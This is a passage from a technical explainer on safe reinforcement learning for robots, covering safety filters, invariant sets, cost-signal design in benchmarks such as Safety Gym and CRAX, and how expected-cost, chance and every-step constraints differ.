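A small terminal set is easier to find but requires longer plans. For the drone, the easiest set to find is the hovering states below the ceiling. From 3 m/s, the drone needs 0.31 seconds to stop, so no 0.2-second plan can end in a hover. The solver would find no solution, although the drone is in no danger. A terminal set that includes every state with h ≥ 0 avoids this.

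**Constraint tightening** leaves a margin for errors in the model. In the version Brunke and colleagues describe, a second controller corrects deviations from the plan, and the designer sets the margin by calculating how large those deviations can get. Thrust needs a margin too, because the corrections use some of it. If they use up to 1 newton either way, the plan can use only thrusts from 1 to 14 newtons. Planned braking then falls from 9.8 to 8.8 m/s², and the largest recoverable speed at 1.5 m falls from 3.13 to 2.8 m/s.

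Margins sized for the worst case can keep the robot from doing its task, so some controllers estimate the model's errors from data. Brunke and colleagues gave two controllers a quadrotor model whose mass was 50 per cent too high. The controller that used this model uncorrected soon broke a position constraint. The other learned a correction from flight data, kept a margin based on the remaining uncertainty, and stayed within bounds.

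**Slack variables** let a plan violate a constraint but penalize the violation. The controller replaces c(x, u) ≤ 0 with c(x, u) ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0, and adds a penalty on ε to its control objective. Schoellig and colleagues give the penalty as λ₁ times the sum of the slacks plus λ₂ times the sum of their squares. With a large enough penalty, the controller commands zero thrust for the drone at 1.5 m and 4 m/s instead of returning an error message.

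The choice of penalty affects whether the controller also violates constraints it could satisfy. Suppose the drone's target is 2.5 m, above the 2 m ceiling, and the control objective is the squared distance from the target. With only a squared penalty, the drone hovers at 2 + 0.5/(1 + λ₂) metres. That is 2.05 m when λ₂ is 9 and 2.005 m when λ₂ is 99, and no finite λ₂ brings it down to 2 m. With a linear penalty and λ₁ of at least 1, it hovers at exactly 2 m. Control engineers call such a penalty exact because it gives the original problem's solution whenever one exists.

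### Backup plans

A predictive safety filter uses the same planning method to check the commands of a separate policy. At each step, the policy proposes an input, and the filter searches for a plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must also satisfy the constraints and reach a terminal set within a fixed number of steps. The filter applies only the first input and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup, which the robot follows only if necessary.

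*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) defines the safe set as all states for which the planning problem has a solution, so the filter doesn't need a formula for the full invariant set. If the solver finds no new plan at some step, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) continues with the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set.

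The drone in the earlier example is at 1.5 m and rising at 2.5 m/s. If a policy commands 15 newtons for a 0.1-second step, the drone ends the step at 1.78 m and 3.02 m/s, too fast to stop below 2 m. The largest thrust that still lets it stop in time is about 7.4 newtons, which takes it to 1.74 m and 2.26 m/s. The backup plan is then to cut the motors, let the drone peak just below 2 m, and use thrust to stop its fall. The barrier function with κ = 5 allowed only 3.5 newtons in the same state because it spreads the braking over more time.

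Both kinds of filter depend on the model. If the real drone is a little faster than predicted, it can end up in a state where the planning problem has no solution. For these cases, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second problem with slack variables in *Predictive control barrier functions*. This second problem always has a solution, and following that solution steers the system back to the states where the original filter works.

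A filter can also hide what the policy has learned. Brunke and colleagues note that the policy may keep choosing actions that would violate the constraints, which makes the filtered behaviour worse than it needs to be. A result of "no violations" then describes the policy and filter together, and readers can infer little from it about the policy alone or how often the filter stepped in.

### Learning the set

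Recent work uses reinforcement learning to find larger invariant sets than engineers can derive by hand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from a small set around a steady flight condition, where a linear controller provably keeps the robot safe. It then trains a backup policy to reach this set from as many other states as possible. The policy earns βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, if the robot arrives safely after N steps, and nothing otherwise, so it learns to reach the set safely and quickly.

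The backup policy is a neural network. While the robot is running, the method simulates this policy from the current state and checks that the robot would stay within the bounds and reach the small set in time. Every state that passes this check belongs to the larger invariant set, so a badly trained backup policy makes that set smaller but doesn't make it unsafe.

Their main test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and a ceiling at 3 m. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m, so it couldn't follow the loop exactly without breaking the constraint. With a hand-designed backup policy, it could recover from 60 per cent of the states relevant to the task. With the learned policy, it could recover from 84 per cent, and near the ceiling the share rose from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent. Being able to recover from more states let the drone follow the loop more closely,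 with tracking errors 46 to 56 per cent lower than with the hand-designed backup. The drone didn't break the ceiling constraint with either policy in 10,000 test episodes.

Those percentages don't measure how much of the largest possible set the method found, since a better backup policy might recover from some of the remaining states. For a simpler wheeled robot with three state variables, Yun and colleagues could check this against a reachability calculation. The learned set covered 98.18 per cent of the largest one on the slice of states they compared, with a longer backup horizon. No such check is practical for the quadrotor. The safety guarantee assumes an exact model, a fast enough controller and a start inside the set.

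*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that handles outside disturbances and needs only a simulator, not its equations. It trains one policy to keep the robot safe and another to push it into danger. For a pendulum, the learned safe set nearly matched the largest one from a grid calculation. The researchers also tested two filters on a simulated four-legged robot under pushes of up to 50 newtons. One left the task policy alone until the last moment, then switched to a backup policy, and kept the robot safe in 38 per cent of 50 trials. The other intervened gradually, like a barrier function, and succeeded in all 50. Oh and colleagues argue that late switching leaves no room for errors in the learned set. Fifty trials can't establish a guarantee, and the theoretical results for the exact set don't automatically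 apply to a neural network's approximation of it.

### What the bound leaves to each method

If an environment specifies only "stay below 2 m", each method still has to find the invariant set, and the help available varies widely between methods. An engineer using safe-control-gym can derive the drone's speed limit from the equations of motion before the first flight. Even then, as Yuan and colleagues point out, a barrier function works only if its safe set lies within the environment's constraints, and someone has to construct such a function.

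A policy that learns only from a cost signal has to learn the speed limit from violations, which come late. Suppose the drone takes off from the floor at full thrust. It passes the point of no return at 1.31 m, when it is rising at 3.7 m/s and its cost is still zero. If it continues at full thrust, it reaches the ceiling 0.17 seconds later, or about eight steps at 50 steps per second. The learning method has to trace the violation back to a mistake made 69 cm below the ceiling. Comparing this policy with a controller that has a ready-made barrier function partly measures the difference in the information each was given.

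Random start states cause a different problem, because some may lie outside the invariant set. Suppose an environment draws the drone's starting height uniformly from 1 to 2 m and its vertical speed uniformly from −2 to 2 m/s. All of these states are within the bounds, but in about 3.4 per cent of them the drone is rising too fast to stop below the ceiling. Even a perfect policy would therefore have violations in about 34 of 1,000 test episodes. A single episode can also contain many violations. If the drone starts at 1.5 m, rising at 4 m/s, and the simulator checks its height 50 times a second, it will be above the ceiling at 26 checks in a row, and no policy can reduce that number.

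Theoretical guarantees usually exclude these cases by assumption. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), for example, shows that a policy without violations exists only if violations can still be avoided from the start state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) applies its safety requirement only to start states from which some policy can be safe, and warns that continuing to optimise for the others damages performance. If a learning method raises a separate penalty for each unsafe start state, the penalties on states that no policy can make safe will keep growing without effect.

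How common such starts are depends on the environment, and a designer can check. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) did so for a custom task modelled on Safety Gym, with a simple robot, a goal and hazards. It divided the states and inputs into a fine grid, tried every input in each state, and marked a state as infeasible if no input reduced a measure of danger. Very few starts fell in the infeasible region under any of three ways of drawing the start positions, so almost all violations in that task were avoidable.

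## Turning violations into a cost signal

Most learned policies have only a cost signal, without a constraint function or a barrier function. The environment's designer decides how to calculate that signal from the requirement.

There are two simple ways to turn a constraint function into a cost. A **binary cost** is 1 when the constraint function is positive and 0 otherwise. A **hinge cost** equals the constraint function when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it grows with the violation. At 2.05 m, 5 cm above its ceiling, the drone has a binary cost of 1 and a hinge cost of 0.05. At 2.5 m, the binary cost is still 1 and the hinge cost is 0.5. Both forms discard the negative values of the constraint function, so a drone 1 cm below the ceiling has the same cost as one on the floor.

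### Safety Gym's five elements

Safety Gym lets users place five kinds of object in a room and choose which kinds carry a cost:

- **Hazards** are the passable circles on the floor described earlier.
- **Vases** are small blocks that represent fragile objects. The robot incurs cost for touching or moving them.
- **Pillars** are rigid, fixed obstacles that the robot must not touch.
- **Buttons** appear in a task where the robot has to press whichever button is highlighted. Pressing any other button incurs cost.
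- **Gremlins** are moving objects that the robot must not touch.

These obstacles are difficult to avoid for different reasons. A pillar blocks the robot's way, so hitting one also slows its progress on the task. A hazard doesn't slow the robot, so a policy that ignores cost has no incentive to go around it. The goal button becomes a wrong button once the robot presses it. Gremlins move quickly, so the robot has to keep out of their path and can be hit even while standing still.

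At each step, Safety Gym reports separate costs for each kind of object, along with an aggregate. ALF, a reinforcement-learning library that supports Safety Gym, lists seven of these separate costs, three for vases (contact, displacement and velocity) and one for each other kind of object. Safety Gym includes each one only when the corresponding event occurs, so a program that reads them has to treat a missing entry as zero.

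The aggregate cost can be the sum of the separate costs or a binary cost that is 1 if any of them is above zero. If the robot touches a pillar while inside a hazard, and each violation has a cost of 1, the sum is 2 and the binary cost is 1.

Ray and colleagues used the binary aggregate with a single threshold in their experiments, although their definition of a CMDP allows a separate threshold for each cost. With one threshold, each policy has one safety score and a Lagrangian method has only one penalty weight to adjust. The usual Lagrangian method can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints, according to Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and using a single threshold avoids this problem.

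The drawback is that a single threshold can't set different limits for different kinds of violation. If it is 20, then 20 steps inside a hazard and 20 steps in contact with a gremlin are equally acceptable. A designer who uses gremlins to represent people might want to allow 20 steps inside hazards but no contact with gremlins, which requires two thresholds. The binary aggregate also doesn't count simultaneous violations separately, so a robot already inside a hazard incurs no extra cost for hitting a vase.

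Ji and colleagues object to the binary default. They quote the lines of Safety Gym's code that replace any positive cost with 1, and argue that the cost of hitting a vase should depend on how fast the vase moves afterwards. They also point out that learning methods usually update the policy from the total cost, so a method learns less when several simultaneous violations count as one.

Ubisoft takes the opposite view and recommends using only binary costs, because they make requirements easier to specify. If every violating step costs 1, a threshold of 25 in a 1,000-step episode allows the robot to violate the constraint 2.5 per cent of the time. A designer can choose that number without knowing the constraint's units. With a hinge cost, a total of 25 could come from a long, slight violation or a short, severe one.

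### Speed limits and boundaries in Safety-Gymnasium

In Safety-Gymnasium's Velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast but has to respect a speed limit. The cost at each step is

cost = 1 if v > v_limit, and 0 otherwise.

The speed v is √(vₓ² + v_y²) for a robot that moves in a plane, where vₓ and v_y are its speeds in the two directions, and |vₓ| for a robot that moves along a line. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the maximum speed that the robot reached after training. A policy that ignores cost therefore exceeds the limit most of the time. When Ji and colleagues trained the four-legged ant with plain PPO, its cost averaged 944 per episode, one for each step above the limit. This cost doesn't measure how far the ant exceeded the limit.

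The paper's main text instead describes this cost as the speed itself. An ant moving at a steady 1 m/s would then incur a cost of 1 at every step, even though its limit is 2.62 m/s. The appendix formula and the documentation page both give the binary version.

The Circle task has a similar ambiguity. The robot earns reward for following a circle but must stay between two walls that it can pass through. In the description, the robot incurs a cost for crossing a wall from inside to outside, which could mean once per crossing. The formula gives a cost of 1 at every step when |x| > x_lim, where x_lim is the distance from the centre to each wall. A robot that leaves once and stays out for 300 steps has a cost of 1 if crossings are counted and 300 if steps are counted.

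A binary cost can also cover several bounds. In one of the suite's robot-hand tasks, the cost is 1 if any of three joints in the forefinger leaves its permitted range. The cost is therefore the same whether one joint is half a degree out of range or all three have moved as far as they can.

### The cost formulas in CRAX

CRAX uses a wider range of cost formulas. In the table, w, β and c_prox are weights the designer chooses, d is the distance from the centre of a hazard, and r is the hazard's radius.

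| Form | Cost per step | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | w if v > v_limit, otherwise 0 | Velocity (default) |
| Hinge | w · max(0, v − v_limit) | Velocity (optional) |
| Scaled hinge | w · max(0, h − h_max)/δ | Height |
| Proximity | c_prox · max(0, 1 − d/r) | Goal and Push, round hazards |
| Quadratic | β · max(0, 1 − d/r)² | Pathway, for the foot deepest in the hazard |
| Count | β × number of restricted feet touching the floor | Lift |

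In the Height task, h is the robot's height and δ sets the scale of the violation. With w = 1 and δ = 0.1 m, a robot 5 cm too high has a cost of 0.5.

The proximity cost is highest at the centre of a hazard and falls to zero at its edge. The quadratic cost does too, but it is much lower for shallow violations. Suppose a foot is 0.45 m from the centre of a hazard with a radius of 0.5 m, so it is a tenth of the way in. With all weights at 1, the cost per step is 1 in binary form, 0.1 in proximity form and 0.01 in quadratic form. Tomilin and colleagues intend this for Pathway, where a robot has to find a path between hazards and grazing the edge of one should add less cost than landing in the middle.

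Different forms of cost can appear in the same room. The third level of Goal has both round and square hazards that the robot can pass through. The square ones use a binary cost, so the robot incurs the same cost at a corner as at the centre, whereas the cost at the edge of a round one is almost zero. Some hazards in Goal are solid, and the robot incurs a fixed cost for each one it is touching.

The tasks also differ in how they combine violations. In Pathway, two feet in the same hazard incur the same cost as the deeper one alone. In Lift, two restricted feet on the floor incur twice the cost of one. In Reach, a robot arm incurs a cost for each hazard it overlaps, but the program checks only a set of points along the arm, so it could miss a small overlap between two points.

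The weights matter as much as the formulas. If a task has only one cost, multiplying its weight by 10 has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 10. If it has several costs, the weights also determine how many steps of one violation count as much as one step of another. A paper that gives the threshold but omits the weights hasn't fully specified the requirement.

### Moving hazards, bombs and double requirements

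*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with floating spheres for flying robots and with "ghosts", circles that drift towards the robot. The robot incurs cost for touching a solid ghost or for being inside a passable one.

Ghosts and hazards use the same rule for calculating cost, but ghosts are harder to avoid because, unlike hazards, they can move toward a parked robot. Zhao and colleagues trained several robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also ignores cost. Replacing eight hazards with eight ghosts raised the cost for every robot. Tasks with the same cost formula and threshold can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

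*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) includes a Run task in which the robot must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, and breaking either requirement adds to the same cost. In the Gather task, the robot collects apples and incurs cost each time it touches a bomb. The cost threshold for Gather is 0.2 per episode, compared with 25 for Run. If each bomb adds 1 to the cost, this allows one bomb in every five episodes.

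Gronauer compared four methods that take cost into account, and some handled the rare costs in Gather better than others. A Lagrangian version of TRPO beat the other three in 10 of the 16 tasks. In Gather, however, its cost exceeded the threshold by 9 per cent with a ball-shaped robot and by 35 per cent with a car, while the other three methods stayed under the threshold with every robot. A Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty using the measured cost, which is noisy when the costly event happens only once in several episodes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gather also has rare rewards and a different threshold. A cleaner test would be to train the same methods on CRAX's Velocity task, once with binary costs and once with hinge costs, with everything else unchanged.

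### Two robots and one speed limit

Suppose two robots have a speed limit of 1 m/s. Robot A exceeds it by 0.05 m/s for 100 steps, and robot B exceeds it by 2 m/s for 10 steps. Both stay within the limit for the rest of the episode. With all weights at 1, their total costs are:

| Cost form | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100 | 10 |
| Hinge | 5 | 20 |
| Squared hinge | 0.25 | 40 |

Each robot behaves the same way in every row, but which one scores worse depends on the cost function. Robot A's binary cost is ten times robot B's, but robot B's hinge cost is four times robot A's, and its squared cost is 160 times robot A's. With a threshold of 15, only robot B is safe under the binary cost and only robot A is safe under the hinge cost.

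The appropriate form depends on the reason for the limit. If the limit exists because the robot's sensors stop working above 1 m/s, they fail no matter how far either robot exceeds it, so it makes sense to count steps. If the limit exists to make collisions less harmful, the size of the excess matters. If the robots weigh the same, robot B at 3 m/s has about eight times the kinetic energy of robot A at 1.05 m/s.

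The form of the cost also affects what a policy learns. Suppose the reward is the distance covered, the threshold is 25, and an episode has 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot can change speed instantly.

With a binary cost, the robot can exceed the limit for 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, and its speed during those steps doesn't affect the cost. Compared with a robot that always obeys the limit, it gains 2.5 m if it moves at 3 m/s during those steps and 5 m if it moves at 5 m/s. The best policy is therefore to sprint as fast as possible for 25 steps and obey the limit the rest of the time.

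With a hinge cost, the extra distance is the total cost multiplied by the duration of a time step. It can't exceed 25 × 0.05, or 1.25 m, and the robot gains no extra distance by sprinting briefly instead of slightly exceeding the speed limit for longer.

With a squared hinge, the best policy is to exceed the speed limit slightly all the time. If the robot exceeds the limit by 0.158 m/s at every step, its total cost is 25 and it gains 7.9 m. If it used up the same cost allowance by moving at 3 m/s, it would gain only about 0.6 m. The same incentive exists in Pathway, where the quadratic cost penalizes grazing many hazards only lightly.

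### Dependence on the time step

Most of these environments add up cost over steps, so the total depends on how long each step lasts. Suppose a robot takes half a second to cross a hazard that adds a binary cost of 1 at each step. The crossing takes 25 steps and has a total cost of 25 if each step lasts 0.02 seconds, but the total is 50 if each step lasts 0.01 seconds.

This affects comparisons between robots in CRAX, where the control step ranges from 0.008 to 0.05 seconds. Tomilin and colleagues apply the same threshold of 25 to every robot. In the Velocity task, with a weight of 1, the ant would reach the threshold after 1.25 seconds above its speed limit, the humanoid after about 0.38 seconds, and the two-legged walker after 0.2 seconds.

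If an episode instead has a fixed number of steps, halving the time step also halves the simulated time. A robot that is in violation a tenth of the time has the same total cost as before, because it is in violation for the same number of steps. But a single crossing of a hazard adds twice as much cost, because it takes twice as many steps.

Discounting adds to the problem because it also applies per step. A discount factor of 0.99 cuts a violation's weight to about 0.37 after 100 steps, which last 5 seconds for the ant and 0.8 seconds for the walker. With the same discount factor, a violation a few seconds ahead therefore counts for much less in the walker's training than in the ant's.

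A designer can make the undiscounted total independent of step length by multiplying each step's cost by its length in seconds. The total is then the number of seconds in violation, which for the crossing is 0.5 in both cases (25 × 0.02 or 50 × 0.01). The threshold has to change too, since 25 would now mean 25 seconds of violation.

Counting time in violation also gives brief events a low cost. A robot that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off may touch it for only a step or two and incur a cost of 1 or 2, while a robot that drives slowly across a hazard can incur a cost of 25. If the collision is more serious, it needs a higher weight or a cost per event.

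### Ending the episode at a violation

If an environment ends the episode at the first violation and assigns that violation a cost of 1, the average total cost per episode is the fraction of episodes with a violation. An average of 0.02 means that the robot broke the constraint in 2 per cent of episodes. This measure is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on how long the violation would have lasted. However, a cost threshold of 25 would allow a violation in every episode, because an episode's total cost can't exceed 1.

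The policy may also benefit from ending the episode early. Suppose the drone's reward at each step is minus the squared distance from its 1.8 m target, and it has only learned to hover at 1.3 m. It receives −0.25 per step, or −125 over 500 steps. If it applies full thrust instead, it passes through the ceiling in about half a second and the episode ends. With steps of 0.02 seconds, its total reward is about −3. Breaking the constraint therefore earns a much higher reward than hovering at 1.3 m, and the policy may learn to do it unless it first learns to hover closer to the target.

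A common remedy is to reward the robot for each step it survives. The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation describes a standard ant task with a default bonus of 1 for each step that the ant is "healthy". If a 1,000-step episode ends at step 100, the ant misses 900 in bonuses.

This makes termination a penalty whose size depends on when the violation happens. At step 990, the robot loses only 10 in bonuses, so termination does little to discourage violations near the end. If the learning method discounts future rewards by 0.99 per step, the lost bonuses are never worth more than 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … adds up to 100. The designer therefore sets the penalty indirectly, through the bonus, the episode length and the discount factor.

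A similar problem arises when an episode ends for a reason other than cost. In CRAX's Pathway task, the episode ends if the robot falls, and a fallen robot can't step in any more hazards. If it would otherwise have incurred a cost of 0.5 per step for the next 60 steps, falling lowers its total cost by 30. Tomilin and colleagues add a separate cost for falling, which removes this incentive if the added cost is large enough.

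Termination also changes the data the policy learns from. No episode includes more than one step above the ceiling, so the policy can't learn how to bring the drone back down. This matters if the real robot would have to recover from a violation and carry on, but not if the violation would destroy it.

### Subtracting a penalty from reward

The other option is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the policy maximises r − p·c, where p is a fixed penalty weight. This works with any reinforcement-learning method and doesn't need a threshold. A designer can also combine it with termination. For example, POMDPPlanners, a package for planning under uncertainty, includes an ant task that subtracts a penalty for unsafe speed and ends the episode when the speed gets too high.

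The penalty per unit of cost, p, is hard to choose. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns the robot 2 extra points of reward and takes 10 steps inside the hazard, each with a cost of 1. The robot gains 2 − 10p by taking it, so it always takes the shortcut if p is 0.19, incurring a cost of 10, and never takes it if p is 0.21, incurring no cost. In a room where the shortcut is worth 4 points, the threshold is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

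If the designer accepts an average cost of 5, the best policy is to take the shortcut in half of all episodes. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. At a penalty of exactly 0.2, the two routes score the same, and so does any mixture of them. A Lagrangian method handles this by moving its penalty up and down around 0.2.

Tomilin and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO with a fixed penalty was safe on seven of the eight tasks at the first level, three at the second and two at the third. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on seven tasks at the first level and all eight at the second and third. So a penalty that is adequate for an easy version of a task can be too small for a harder one.

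The comparison favours PPO-Lagrangian in one respect, because only it was given the threshold of 25. The fixed-penalty method might have done better if its penalty had been tuned separately for each level. PPO-Lagrangian was safe, but its rewards were modest. It had the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24 cases, and the fixed-penalty method did in 1.

Subtraction also hides information from readers. A score of 80 could mean a reward of 80 with no violations or a reward of 100 with a penalty of 20. Researchers can avoid this by recording cost separately, even if the learning method combines it with the reward.

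### The argument for separate costs

Ray and colleagues argue that environments should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints are a natural way to do so. They don't claim that any particular algorithm is the right one.

The argument for constraints starts from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A constraint expresses this directly. Critics reply that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, because someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they already do with rewards. That is a fair answer to the claim that constraints are incompatible with learning from feedback, but a badly written cost function is still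 just as dangerous. Researchers at Ubisoft also note that a CMDP leaves the designer to define both the cost functions and the thresholds.

Their second reason is the one given earlier, that a designer can't tell before training how safe a given penalty will make the policy. Some penalty weight often leads to the same policy as a given threshold on a separate cost, but the designer has to know which weight to use. In the shortcut example, that means knowing that any weight above 0.2 prevents violations. This is harder to know in Safety Gym, where the rooms are different in every episode.

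Ray and colleagues make the same complaint about other definitions of safety based on reward alone, such as one that requires the total reward to vary little between episodes. A robot that knocks over the same vase in every episode could meet that requirement. They also reject defining safety as never entering a state from which the robot can't return, because some irreversible actions are good.

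Their third reason is that a fixed penalty, even a well-chosen one, affects only the robot's final policy and doesn't ensure that the robot is safe while it is learning. This is true, but a separate cost signal doesn't ensure it either. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework doesn't by itself provide a way to stay safe during training, and none of the methods that Gronauer tested avoided violations throughout training. A separate signal does provide a record of the violations, which a method can respond to.

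They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A threshold can represent that point, but a fixed penalty can't, because it keeps rewarding further reductions. A saturation point is plausible for a motor that can tolerate a few seconds of overheating, but less plausible for collisions with people, where 5 is better than 20 and 0 is better than 5. Their own rules for comparing methods also don't treat all methods that meet the threshold as equal. If two of them earn the same reward, the one that incurred less cost during training is preferred.

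Finally, they conjecture that separate costs will be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. The rule may be easier to reuse than its cost threshold. If each step of contact has a cost of 1, half a second of contact adds up to 10 for a robot with CRAX's longest time step and about 62 for one with its shortest, so a designer who reuses the cost function also has to revise the threshold.

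## Average, probabilistic and every-step requirements

A cost signal produces one number per step. To decide whether a policy is safe, a researcher combines those numbers, first over the steps of an episode and then over many episodes. If each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, the researcher might require a low average cost, a small chance of any violation, or no violation at all. The choice of requirement can change which of two policies ranks as safer.

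### Two policies with the same average

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each step in a hazard costs 1, and the cost threshold d is 25. Policy 1 spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode. Policy 2 avoids hazards in 97.5 per cent of episodes, but in the other 2.5 per cent it spends all 1,000 steps in one. Both policies have an average cost of 25 per episode (for policy 2, 0.025 × 1,000 = 25), so both satisfy an expected-cost constraint. However, the chance of entering a hazard during an episode is 100 per cent for policy 1 and 2.5 per cent for policy 2.

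Which policy is safer depends on the hazard. If the first step inside destroys the robot, policy 1 loses a robot in every episode and policy 2 loses one in every 40 episodes. If the robot overheats only after 30 steps inside, policy 1 never loses a robot and policy 2 still loses one in every 40 episodes.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee a cost of at most d in every episode. The method also guarantees with high probability that every policy chosen during training has an average cost within the threshold. That probability applies to the learning process rather than to individual episodes, so Policy 2 could have such a guarantee at 99.9 per cent and still spend one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard.

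### Eight demands on one cost signal

In the table below, c_t is the cost at step t, C is the total cost of an episode, E is an average over episodes and P is a probability. The 5 per cent limits are only examples.

| Requirement | Formula | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Met | Met |
| Expected mean cost per step | E[C/1,000] ≤ 0.025 | Met | Met |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ 0.025 for every t | Depends on timing | Met |
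| Chance constraint on the total | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | Met (0%) | Met (2.5%) |
| Joint chance constraint | P(c_t > 0 at any step) ≤ 0.05 | Broken (100%) | Met (2.5%) |
| Almost-sure total cost | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Met | Broken |
| Expected peak cost | E[highest c_t] ≤ 0.05 | Broken (1) | Met (0.025) |
| Every-step bound | P(c_t ≤ 0) = 1 for every t | Broken | Broken |

In mathematics, "almost sure" means "with probability one". Only policy 2 satisfies the joint chance constraint, and only policy 1 satisfies the almost-sure limit on total cost.

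*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists the mean cost per step separately from the total. If every episode has the same length, a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other. They differ when episodes can end early. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each of 10 steps in a hazard, then falls over and ends the episode at step 100, its total cost is low (10) but its mean cost is high (0.1).

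A limit on the expected cost at each step is stricter than either, because low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another (*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, 2026). Policy 1 fails if it always enters the hazard at step 400, because its expected cost at that step is 1. It passes if its 25 steps in the hazard fall at random times, because its expected cost is then 0.025 at every step.

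An episode's peak cost is its highest cost at any step. Limiting the peak in every episode is therefore the same as limiting the cost at every step. Limiting the expected peak is weaker, because episodes with a low peak can offset episodes with a high one. With a binary cost, the peak is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected peak equals the probability of a violation during an episode.

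Sometimes the kind of danger determines which requirement is needed. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A limit on average energy use would let the battery run out on some trips if the car used little energy on others, so the limit has to apply to the total used on every trip.

### Three safety levels and seven formulations

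Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels, which they define with constraint functions:

- **Level III:** every constraint function is at most zero at every step.
- **Level II:** at each step, each constraint holds with at least a stated probability.
- **Level I:** the designer only encourages the robot to meet the constraints, through a penalty on violations or a limit on the expected total.

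*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven formulations, most of which match one of the three levels.

| Formulation | What it limits | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected total cost | I |
| 2 | Expected number of steps in unsafe states | I |
| 3 | Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | II, but stricter at the same probability |
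| 4 | Expected cost at each step | II with a binary cost, otherwise closest to I |
| 5 | Total cost, with probability one | No direct match |
| 6 | Cost at each step, with probability one | III |
| 7 | As 6, with a limit that changes over time | III |

The survey also allows discounting in formulations 1, 2 and 5. Formulation 5 has no direct match because it puts a firm cap on every episode but permits violations below that cap, as policy 1 shows.

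The gap between Level II and formulation 3 grows with the length of the episode. Suppose a drone stays below its ceiling with 99 per cent probability at each of 1,000 steps. If its violations all fall in the same episodes, only 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation. If the steps are independent, the chance of an episode without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Both cases meet Level II at 99 per cent, so a paper that reports "99 per cent constraint satisfaction" has to specify whether it means steps or episodes.

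Some methods weaken the requirement further and require the stated probability only on average over the steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) rewrites chance constraints in this form so that a learning method can handle them like rewards. It notes that meeting the average is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and tightens the constraint to compensate. Policy 1 is outside the hazard at 97.5 per cent of steps but has a violation in every episode.

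Brunke and colleagues' formula for the expected total adds up the constraint function itself, which is negative when the robot is within its bounds. As written, one step at 1 m below the ceiling would cancel ten steps at 10 cm above it. The cost signals in the previous section avoid this by replacing negative values with zero. Wachi and colleagues assume in their survey that costs are never negative, and several of their proofs depend on this assumption.

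### From an average count to a probability

An expected count of violations does limit the chance of a violation, but only if the count is small. Let N be the number of violating steps in an episode, and let A_t be the event that step t is a violation. Then

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_T) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_T) = E[N].

The inequality is Boole's. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The equality holds because P(A_t) is the average of a number that is 1 if step t is a violation and 0 otherwise, and these numbers add up to N. The steps don't have to be independent.

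A threshold of 25 guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 25. Every probability is at most 1, so this gives no information about how many episodes contain a violation. The threshold has to be below 1 to guarantee a limit on that share. For example, a threshold of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain a violation.

The guarantee can be much stricter than the designer intended. The expected count equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of violating steps in episodes with a violation. This is 1 × 25 for policy 1 and 0.025 × 1,000 for policy 2. If violations typically last 25 steps, a threshold of 0.05 permits them in only 0.2 per cent of episodes. A threshold of 1.25 would give the intended 5 per cent, but it would allow a violation in every episode if the policy learned to keep violations short.

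This is one reason to constrain the probability directly. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that doing so gives a better tradeoff between task performance and safety than limiting the cumulative cost, and illustrates this in simulations.

Control engineers have also long used Boole's inequality to split a joint chance constraint into one constraint per step. To keep the probability of any violation over 1,000 steps to at most 5 per cent, they can allow 0.005 per cent at each step. For a robot that runs indefinitely, an equal split would allow no risk at any step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes computing policies for that case without conservative approximations as an open challenge.

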